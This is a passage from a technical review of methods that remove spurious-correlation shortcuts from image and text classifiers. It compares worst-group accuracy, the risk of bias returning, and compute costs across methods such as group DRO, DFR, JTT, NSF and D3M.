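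| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCoDogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 7.3 | 22.8 | 31.4 |
| Balanced retraining | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Group DRO | 8.7 | 23.7 | 10.8 |
| Last-layer retraining | 9.2 | 24.5 | 11.4 |
| JTT | 7.1 | 26.8 | 11.4 |
| Adapted unlearning (four methods) | 12.8 to 28.2 | 28.9 to 47.8 | 21.0 to 45.8 |

Balanced retraining resisted amplification best, while all four unlearning methods left a shortcut that amplification could reactivate. But on Waterbirds, balanced retraining's worst-group accuracy before amplification was only 50.3%, compared with 81.3% for last-layer retraining.

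In some cases accuracy fell only slightly because it was already low. With standard training on Waterbirds, it started at 11.8%. The conflict shortcut rate, the share of conflicting examples on which the model gives the shortcut's answer, shows the change more clearly. It rose from 53.2% to 89.1%.

The figures for last-layer retraining on Waterbirds can't all be right. The shortcut rate rose by 38.2 points to 55.4%. With only two labels, the shortcut rate is the error rate on conflicting examples, so worst-group accuracy can be at most 44.6%, but the reported fall of 9.2 points would leave it at 72.1%. If the shortcut rate is correct, worst-group accuracy fell by at least 36.7 points, and last-layer retraining is much more vulnerable than it appears in the table. The figures for balanced retraining on CelebA have a smaller inconsistency of the same kind. Their shortcut rate implies that worst-group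 accuracy fell by at least 5.7 points, but the reported fall is 2.7.

### Controls and limits of the test

Lu and Ji repeated the procedure with random directions, which changed worst-group accuracy by 0.2 points or less on average. Directions estimated from shuffled attribute labels lowered it by 0.3 to 1.2 points, compared with 16.5 to 32.2 points for directions estimated from the real labels. The random directions are a weak control because the features have 2,048 dimensions, so an image has very little along any random direction to amplify.

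A better control was to amplify the direction that separates the two classes. This lowered worst-group accuracy by 18 to 28 points but changed the shortcut rate by at most 2.5 points, whereas amplifying the attribute directions raised the shortcut rate by 18 to 36 points. A fall in worst-group accuracy therefore indicates a shortcut only if the shortcut rate also rises.

The result also depends heavily on how much of the class direction the test removes in step 1. On CelebA, the average fall was 38.7 points when Lu and Ji removed none of it and 1.9 points when they removed all of it. This may be because the test mostly disturbs information about the label, or because the shortcut itself lies along the class direction, which one would expect in biased data.

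The ten-example model supports the second interpretation. Its class direction is (1, 1.6), so the spurious input makes up most of it. For the model with three deletions, removing half of the class direction still exposes the shortcut, with a margin of −0.30 after amplification. Removing all of it gives a margin of 0.85, so the test misses the shortcut even though it is still there. The small effect on CelebA therefore doesn't refute the test, but the size of any fall depends on how much of the class direction is removed, and there is no obvious correct amount.

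Amplification may also produce features that no real photograph would have. The class average lies close to the aligned examples, as in the ten-example model, so amplification moves conflicting examples much further than aligned ones. If the held-out waterbirds have the same mix of backgrounds as the training set, those on land are about 19 times as far from the class average as those on water.

The test needs labels for both the class and the attribute, and it checks only one linear direction per class in the last set of features. Lu and Ji caution that a small effect doesn't rule out that the shortcut could be reactivated in some other way.

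### What can be inferred for influence-based corrections?

The CelebA version of Fast Model Debias leaves the features unchanged, so a probing classifier would predict gender from them as accurately as before. The remaining counterfactual bias of 0.072 suggests that the last layer still responds to gender or something correlated with it. If so, amplification would probably bring some errors back.

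D3M retrains the network from scratch, so it is most similar to balanced retraining among the methods in the table. But D3M stops deleting training examples well before the groups are equal, which leaves some correlation in the data. It would probably resist amplification less well than balanced retraining.

The effect of influence tuning is the hardest to predict. It changes the features themselves, so it could make the attribute harder to read from them. But the influence difference rebounded during each round of ordinary training, which suggests that the shortcut was suppressed rather than removed.

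### Reweighting word-label correlations

Weakening a correlation in the training data doesn't guarantee that the model stops using it. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) examined this in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* for natural language inference and duplicate question detection, two tasks where no single word should reveal the label. In the inference dataset SNLI, "nobody" appears in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other training pairs.

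They gave each training example i a weight qᵢ and optimised the weights so that every word would occur equally often with every label:

(Σ qᵢ over examples with word j and label y) / (Σ qᵢ over examples with word j) = 1 / number of labels

They did this simultaneously for all words that occur in at least 100 examples, then trained on the weighted data. The table gives the average deviation from an even split for single words and for 200 random pairs of adjacent words. QNLI is another inference dataset, and QQP contains pairs of questions from Quora.

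| Dataset | Words balanced | Words, before | Words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 4,386 | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

The weights reduced thousands of correlations without eliminating them. On MultiNLI, where the words were already fairly balanced, the average deviation rose from 0.022 to 0.084, so Serrano and colleagues left that dataset out of the rest of the study.

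To test the trained models, they took the 50 words most strongly associated with each label. They compared accuracy on test examples where such a word appears with its usual label and on examples where it appears with a different label. They used a permutation test to calculate the probability of a difference that large if errors fell at random between the two sets.

For RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, reweighting raised the largest of three p-values from 2 × 10⁻²³ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ on SNLI and from 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ on QQP, so the bias was still clear on both datasets. On QNLI, there was only weak evidence of bias before reweighting and no significant bias after it. Smaller networks trained from scratch on the reweighted data were clearly biased on all three datasets, so pretraining can't be the only source of the bias.

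These p-values measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the bias. When they are converted to standard errors, the average difference on SNLI fell from about 10.7 to 7.6, which suggests the accuracy gap shrank by around 30%.

Serrano and colleagues offer three explanations:

- Extra weight doesn't add variety. The 13 unusual examples with "nobody" are still only 13 examples, however much each one counts.
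- Some unusual examples may be of poor quality because of how the dataset was made. SNLI's first sentences describe photographs, which rarely settle what someone's favourite thing is, so "favorite" mostly appears in pairs labelled neutral.
- Balancing single words made pairs of words less balanced, and a model can learn the old shortcut through those pairs.

The third explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't show that the models used the word pairs. Uneven weights also make the label shares of rare pairs noisier, so part of the increase may be due to chance. The first explanation fits the earlier result that reweighting doesn't change the max-margin solution for linear models. An influence-based method chooses examples by their effect on the model instead of by word counts, so it could in principle act on word pairs too, but this study doesn't test one.

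### Does the shortcut return with further training?

Retraining the last layer on biased data is often enough to bring a shortcut back. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, trained RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from short biographies. They measured the correlation, across occupations, between the share of women and the model's accuracy gap between women and men. It was 0.76 with standard training and 0.32 when they removed biographies to leave equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. They then froze the second model's features and retrained its last layer on the original data, and the correlation rose to 0.70.

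How easily gender could be read from the features predicted how much bias would return after retraining. Deleting names and gendered words from the biographies made gender hardest to read, and retraining barely changed the correlation, from 0.70 to 0.71. But the deletion had lowered the correlation so little that there was not much to restore. The result also depends on the measure, since the model trained on balanced biographies stayed low on another of the paper's bias measures, at 1.32 after retraining compared with 9.70 for the uncorrected model.

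In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) ran two tests on CelebA images. In one, they continued standard training of the whole network for 30 passes through the biased data. In the other, they froze the features and trained a new last layer on the same data. They also tried a penalty that pulls together the average features of men and women within each class, much as embedding tuning does. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs.

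| Training | Corrected network | After 30 more passes | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 43.9% | 40.9% | 40.0% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 42.6% | 40.7% |
| JTT | 81.1% | 42.8% | 36.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | 80.6% | 43.7% | 42.2% |
| Group DRO with the penalty | 88.0% | 44.4% | 64.1% |
| Last-layer retraining with the penalty | 81.9% | 63.5% | 44.4% |

Without the penalty, every correction was lost in both tests. The penalty protected the group DRO correction only against a new last layer, and the last-layer retraining correction only against further training of the whole network. The 63.5% figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 12.7 points.

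These losses don't prove that the corrected networks had kept the shortcut. The extra training used the data that created it, and a network that had never learned the shortcut would probably learn it from them too. The ten-example model reaches the same weights from any starting point. Detecting a retained shortcut would require showing that it comes back faster than it first appeared, and Deng and colleagues don't make that comparison.

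Results for fine-tuning on other data are mixed:

- Lee, Jung and Moon (2023), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on an unbiased task and then on a biased one. The networks became biased on the original task as well.
- In the reverse order, Lee and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning on an unbiased task left some of the earlier bias in place on two datasets but not on CelebA.
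- *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) reports that biases from pretraining tend to survive fine-tuning even when the new data don't contain them. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, also found that ordinary fine-tuning can fail to remove reliance on a spurious attribute.
- For social biases in language models, *Debiasing isn't enough!* (2022) tracked corrected models during fine-tuning and saw bias scores rise on every task. It cites an earlier paper that had reached the opposite conclusion.
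- *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness* (2024) may partly explain the disagreement, since it found that the outcome depends on how biased the fine-tuning data are.

### When is an unused attribute harmless?

An encoded attribute does little harm if nobody changes the network and its last layer ignores the attribute, which is the aim of *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Lu and Ji also made the last layer of one unlearned Waterbirds network more resistant by retraining it on both ordinary and amplified features. This cut the conflict shortcut rate under amplification from 86.5% to 23.3% without changing the features. On CelebA, however, the same procedure cut worst-group accuracy on ordinary images from 81.8% to 50.6%.

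Removing the attribute can destroy information that another task needs. When Deng and colleagues added their penalty to group DRO, the accuracy of predicting gender from the features fell from 92.5% to 72.2% (always answering "woman" would score about 61%), and the accuracy of detecting lipstick fell from 88.4% to 67.8%. They also trained a new last layer on each network's features to recognise smiles. On this task, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 79.6% for group DRO but lowered it from 71.3% to 68.0% for JTT.

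The attribute matters more when someone reuses the features for a new task, continues training on biased data, or applies the network to images that show the attribute more strongly than the test images did. Before such reuse, training a new last layer on the biased data and measuring its worst-group accuracy tests for harm more directly than a probing classifier, which can also detect harmless attributes.

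## What does the correction cost in accuracy, and do simpler methods do as well?

On the standard image datasets, simple methods that use group labels reach about the same worst-group accuracy as deletion with D3M, with far less compute. Most corrections also lower average accuracy by a few points on data with the same mix of groups as the training set. Whether that loss was avoidable depends on how reliably the core attribute can be identified from the input.

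### When is a loss unavoidable?

Suppose that two labels are equally common and that the spurious attribute matches the label 95% of the time. The core attribute, as far as the model can read it from the input, matches the label 85% of the time, and the two attributes are independent given the label. Which attribute the model follows matters only when they disagree. Only the spurious attribute is right on 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25% of examples, and only the core attribute is right on 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25%. Following the spurious attribute therefore gives an average accuracy 10 points higher than following the core attribute. If the core attribute matches the label 97% of the time instead, these figures become 2.85% and 4.85%, and the best predictor ignores the spurious attribute.

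| Rule | Aligned examples | Conflicting examples | Average, training mix | Average, equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the spurious attribute | 100% | 0% | 95% | 50% |
| Follow a core attribute that is right 85% of the time | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Follow a core attribute that is right 97% of the time | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |

With the weaker core attribute, no method can remove the shortcut without losing 10 points of accuracy on data like the training set. The trade is still worthwhile for someone who cares about the conflicting examples, because accuracy on them rises by 8.5 points for each point of average accuracy lost. The corrected model is also better on average when fewer than 85% of the examples are aligned. With the stronger core attribute, removing the shortcut need not reduce accuracy, so any loss comes from the method.

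Even if the core attribute is more reliable overall, ignoring the spurious attribute necessarily lowers accuracy when some inputs contain stronger evidence about the spurious attribute than about the core one. Suppose the bird is visible in 94% of photographs and hidden in the other 6%, where the model has to guess. The core attribute is again right 97% of the time. But a model that uses the background only when the bird is hidden scores 94 + 0.95 × 6 = 99.7%, so ignoring the background lowers accuracy by 2.7 points.

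In Waterbirds the bird determines the label, so a network that recognised every bird would lose no accuracy by ignoring the background. Real networks do lose a little. Kumar retrained a network with every group sampled equally and reports that overall accuracy rose from 85.8% to 92.3%. Those figures are plain averages over a test set in which the background conflicts with the bird in half of the images. When the same group accuracies are weighted by the training counts, accuracy falls from 97.0% to 95.3%. The retrained network still got 14% of the waterbirds on land wrong, and when it can't recognise a bird, the background would usually have helped if most backgrounds match the birds, as they do in the training data. Better bird recognition would reduce this loss, so it reflects the limits of the network and its training data, not of the photographs.

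### Four methods that need no attribution

Group balancing gives every group equal weight in training. One version discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest, which leaves 224 images in the Waterbirds dataset (4 groups of 56). The other keeps the whole dataset and draws each training batch evenly from the groups. Both need group labels for the training set.

Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group. It keeps one weight per group and trains on the weighted sum of the group losses. After each step, it multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows with that group's loss, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. A large network can bring every group's training loss close to zero by memorising the exceptions, and the group weights then make little difference, so Sagawa and colleagues combine the method with a strong penalty on the network's parameters or early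 stopping. They also add C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, because models generalise worse on small groups. With C = 1, this adds 0.13 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.02 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Group DRO needs group labels for both the training and validation data.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), a method from Kirichenko and colleagues, retrains a model's last layer on a small set with groups of equal size. Only that set needs group labels, and researchers usually take it from the validation data.

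Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network briefly, collects the training examples the network gets wrong, and trains a second network with more weight on them. It needs no group labels for training. But the length of the first run matters a great deal, and Kumar points out that in practice researchers choose that length with group-labelled validation data.

### How does D3M compare?

Jain and colleagues compared D3M with all four methods. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

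| Method | Group labels | CelebA-Age | CelebA, blond hair | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 56.7% | 45.9% | 57.9% | 67.2% |
| AUTO-D3M | none | 76.0% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| JTT | validation | 61.0% | 81.6% | 63.6% | 72.6% |
| DFR | validation | 70.4% | 88.4% | 89.0% | 74.7% |
| D3M | validation | 75.6% | 90.0% | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| Balanced batches | training and validation | 75.6% | 88.4% | 81.2% | 68.4% |
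| Balanced subset | training and validation | 68.5% | 88.3% | 85.5% | 67.8% |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 74.8% | 90.6% | 72.5% | 77.7% |

D3M has the best result among the methods that use only validation labels, except on Waterbirds, where DFR leads. Jain and colleagues attribute this lead to DFR's training on the validation images, which include more waterbirds on land than the training set does. This is plausible, although D3M also uses those images. The lead is too small to rank the two methods, because with 642 test images in the group, each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points. On balanced accuracy, D3M is slightly ahead, at 91.5% against 90.9%.

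The blond-hair results are even closer together, with five methods between 88.3% and 90.6%. If the worst group is the 180 blond men of the official test set, the standard error is above 2 points. D3M has its clearest advantage on CelebA-Age, where it beats DFR by 5 points and JTT by 15. But balanced batches do equally well there, so someone who has training labels gains no accuracy from attribution.

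Discarding data to balance groups can lower accuracy substantially. In MultiNLI, the smallest of the six groups has 1,521 sentence pairs, so a balanced subset contains at most 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs. Training on such a subset lowered balanced accuracy from 80.9% to 73.6% and raised worst-group accuracy by less than a point. D3M raised both on the same dataset, so the loss was due to the balancing method. On Waterbirds, by contrast, 224 images were enough to reach 85.5% worst-group accuracy, probably because the network had already learned many useful features of birds from ImageNet.

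### Average accuracy in a larger comparison

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, propose a method called Neutralizing Spurious Features (NSF), which needs no group labels and no influence scores. It works on the features of a network with standard training:

1. Average the features of each class to find its centre.
2. Mark the examples that lie closer to another class's centre than to their own. These are probably the conflicting ones.
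3. Average the marked and the unmarked examples of a class separately, and take the midpoint as the centre that the class would have without the correlation.
4. Learn one scale and one offset per feature, so that examples move towards the corrected centre of their class.
5. Train a new last layer on equal numbers of marked and unmarked examples.

For a simplified model, they prove that step 2 separates the two kinds perfectly if the spurious feature is strong enough. The condition has the same form as the one Fazla and Hashemi derived for early training, and the ten-example model meets it. The conflicting example (1, −2) lies on the wrong side because its dot product with the class direction (1, 1.6) is 1 − 3.2 = −2.2. With a weaker shortcut, the method would mark no examples and have nothing to correct.

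Each cell below gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy. The Waterbirds average must reflect the training set's mix of groups, because with worst-group accuracy at 72.6%, a plain average over the test images could not exceed 97.0%.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.3%, 72.6% | 95.6%, 47.2% | 82.1%, 68.1% | 92.3%, 57.1% |
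| JTT | 93.3%, 86.7% | 88.0%, 81.1% | 78.6%, 72.6% | 91.1%, 69.3% |
| NSF | 95.7%, 91.1% | 88.7%, 84.3% | 80.4%, 73.1% | 87.2%, 79.5% |
| DFR | 94.2%, 92.9% | 91.3%, 88.3% | 82.1%, 74.7% | 87.2%, 70.1% |
| Group DRO | 93.5%, 91.4% | 92.9%, 88.9% | 81.4%, 77.7% | 88.9%, 69.9% |

The loss in average accuracy varies widely. DFR raises worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 6.6 points with no loss in average accuracy. On CelebA, NSF loses 6.9 points of average accuracy, while group DRO loses 2.7 and still does better in the worst group. Group labels give a method more information during training, but they don't change what is in the photographs, so most of NSF's loss on CelebA must be avoidable. Fast Model Debias lost only 1.5 points on CelebA in its own paper's experiments.

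Averaged over the four datasets, worst-group accuracy is 82.01% for NSF and 81.98% for group DRO. The averages are this close only because NSF leads by almost 10 points on CivilComments, while group DRO is ahead on the other three datasets.

A correction can do more harm than good when a network barely relies on a shortcut, as happened when Li and colleagues reversed the CelebA task to predict gender, with hair colour as the spurious attribute. Standard training already reached 98.6% accuracy on average and 90.6% in the worst group. The correction raised worst-group accuracy by 1.9 points but lowered average accuracy by 2.8, which tripled the overall error rate.

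Chest X-rays show the opposite situation. On the CheXpert dataset, NSF raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 70.2% but lowered average accuracy from 89.8% to 81.9%. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 74.5% and lowered average accuracy to 78.9%. A radiograph often leaves the diagnosis uncertain, so part of this loss in average accuracy may be unavoidable, as with the core attribute that is right 85% of the time, but the experiment can't show how much.

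NSF also learns its feature transformation from the validation data, though without using the group labels, so on Waterbirds it has the same advantage as DFR. Much of its gain comes from simple balancing. Training a new last layer on equal numbers of marked and unmarked examples, without transforming the features, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 72.6% to 86.9%.

### Differences between baselines

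Worst-group accuracies are comparable only within one study, because the baselines differ widely. With standard training, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 11.8% in Lu and Ji's experiments, 57.3% in Kumar's, 57.9% in those of Jain and colleagues, and 72.6% in Li and colleagues' table. A method that reaches 81% is 69 points above the lowest of these baselines and 8 points above the highest. The studies differ in network size, weight penalty and length of training, and Sagawa and colleagues found that the weight penalty and length of training alone can change worst-group accuracy greatly.

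The corrected models' scores vary between comparisons as much as the baselines' do. On Waterbirds, group DRO scores 72.5% in the D3M comparison and 91.4% in the NSF one, and JTT scores 63.6% and 86.7%. In the D3M comparison, Jain and colleagues used a smaller network (18 layers instead of 50) and trained for at most 20 passes. They also set the learning rate for group DRO and JTT to a tenth of D3M's, so these two methods may have needed longer training. D3M's large lead over them on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that it is the better method.

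Even a single table may combine results from several studies. On MultiNLI, the two papers report identical average and worst-group accuracy for JTT, DFR and group DRO, which suggests that both copied the figures from earlier publications. If so, D3M's 1.3-point lead over DFR on that dataset does not come from matched runs. One paper also describes the averages as balanced accuracy, while the other treats them as accuracy on the original mix, so at least one description is probably wrong.

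### When conflicting examples are very rare

DFR and group DRO look much weaker when data are scarce. Delzer and Bender (April 2026) trained networks on 800 images in which the spurious attribute matched the label 98% of the time, so each group in which the two disagreed had eight training images and two validation images. They applied several corrections to the same networks, including counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). CFKD generates altered images that change the network's answer. An expert then checks whether the true label has changed too, and the images whose label has not changed are added to the training data.

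The table gives worst-group accuracy with true group labels. In "Squares", the brightness of a small square determines the label, and the background brightness is spurious. In "Smiling", the spurious attribute is the opacity of a watermark, and in the tissue images it is the hospital. The follicle data are an exception to the design. They have at least 93 training images per group, and the spurious attribute is follicle size.

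| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| CelebA, smiling | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Tissue images | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Ovarian follicles | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

DFR had only 32 images to learn from, and the networks had usually memorised them and already classified them all correctly. The loss was therefore almost zero, and the last layer barely changed. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend held-out images for this reason, but Delzer and Bender limited every method to the same data. DFR worked well on the follicles, where the network started at 81.6% on the balanced set.

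CFKD's advantage is harder to interpret because its expert was a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation. This gave CFKD information that none of the other methods had. A human expert would have to make the same judgements for thousands of generated images.

None of the tested methods uses instance attribution. D3M would probably have trouble here too, since it averages scores over the validation examples of each group, and an average over two images is mostly noise. It is also very hard to choose settings with two validation images, and the study found models that performed well on validation data but generalised badly.

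Missing group labels made matters worse. The researchers tried to recover them by clustering heatmaps of the pixels the network relied on. This worked almost perfectly for the squares and failed completely for gender in CelebA. For the watermarks, only 20% of the images assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there.

### Can a cheaper score replace attribution?

AUTO-D3M's main advantage is that it needs no group labels. Kumar's blur test (August 2026), which builds on the blurring experiment described earlier, doesn't need them either and takes only two forward passes per training image. Images whose predicted label changes when blurred go into a separate pseudo-group for their class, and a new network is then trained with all pseudo-groups sampled equally.

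The test flagged 462 Waterbirds images, including 169 of the 240 conflicting ones. Although most of the flagged images were aligned, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% with true group labels. AUTO-D3M raised it from 57.9% to 81.0% on the same dataset. The networks differ, so the comparison isn't matched, but it gives no sign that AUTO-D3M's hundred extra models improved accuracy more.

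There is much less evidence for the blur test. Waterbirds also suits it unusually well, because blurring hides the bird more than the background. If the shortcut were a small hospital tag on an X-ray, blurring would erase the shortcut instead, and the test might flag the wrong images.

Simple difficulty scores show how badly a cheap substitute can fail on a new dataset. Dharmasiri and colleagues (July 2025) ranked training examples by the distance between the network's predicted probabilities and the correct label, then trained on 40% of the data. These are the worst-group accuracies:

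| Training subset | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2% | 58.9% | 73.8% | 60.5% | 77.4% |
| Hardest examples | 74.6% | 38.3% | 78.5% | 46.0% | 63.0% |
| Easiest examples | 30.2% | 79.0% | 58.6% | 46.0% | 43.2% |
| Random, groups as equal as possible | 83.3% | 71.1% | 78.5% | 57.6% | 72.0% |

Keeping the hardest examples helps on Waterbirds but hurts accuracy badly on CelebA, where keeping the easiest ones works better than even the balanced subset. This is probably because CelebA's labels are inconsistent, so its hardest examples include many mislabeled ones. Balancing lowered worst-group accuracy on both text datasets. In another experiment, Dharmasiri and colleagues fixed the number of examples per group and varied only which ones they kept. Choosing the hardest in each group gave equal or worse results than choosing at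 random.

These failures are the best argument for attribution, because D3M's scores can help to separate mislabelled faces from correctly labelled blond men, which difficulty scores can't do. However, Jain and colleagues did not compare D3M with difficulty scores.

### What does attribution add for its compute?

| Method | Group labels | Work beyond one standard training run |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced subset | training and validation | none (it trains on fewer examples) |
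| Group DRO | training and validation | often many more passes through the data |
| DFR | validation | retraining the last layer |
| JTT | validation | a short first run |
| NSF | none | a few seconds once the features are stored |
| Blur test | none | two forward passes per example and a second run |
| D3M | validation | 100 runs, their gradients and a final run |
| AUTO-D3M | none | the same as D3M |

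Jain and colleagues train on Waterbirds for up to 20 passes, but computing D3M's scores takes up to 2,000 training passes and another 100 for gradients. The table leaves out the search for good settings. Counting it would narrow the gap somewhat, because D3M ran with its default settings while group DRO and JTT depend on tuning. Group DRO can also converge slowly, and Delzer and Bender needed several hundred passes in many cases and over a thousand in some, though training on 800 images still took less than two hours.

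Deleting examples by attribution, as D3M does, removes fewer of them than equalising group sizes, about a third as many on CelebA-Age. This is an advantage only over other methods that discard data, because training on balanced batches keeps every example and performs as well as D3M on that dataset.

The scores also identify particular examples and give a reason to suspect them. JTT and the blur test produce lists too, but these include any example that is difficult for the network or on which its predictions are fragile. D3M's list led its developers to mislabelled faces that reweighting would have left in the data. The corrected dataset can then be used to train many later models, which spreads the computation spent on the scores across them. Deletion is also possible for people who control the data but not the training procedure, for instance because they train models through an outside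 service. They can't use group DRO or DFR.
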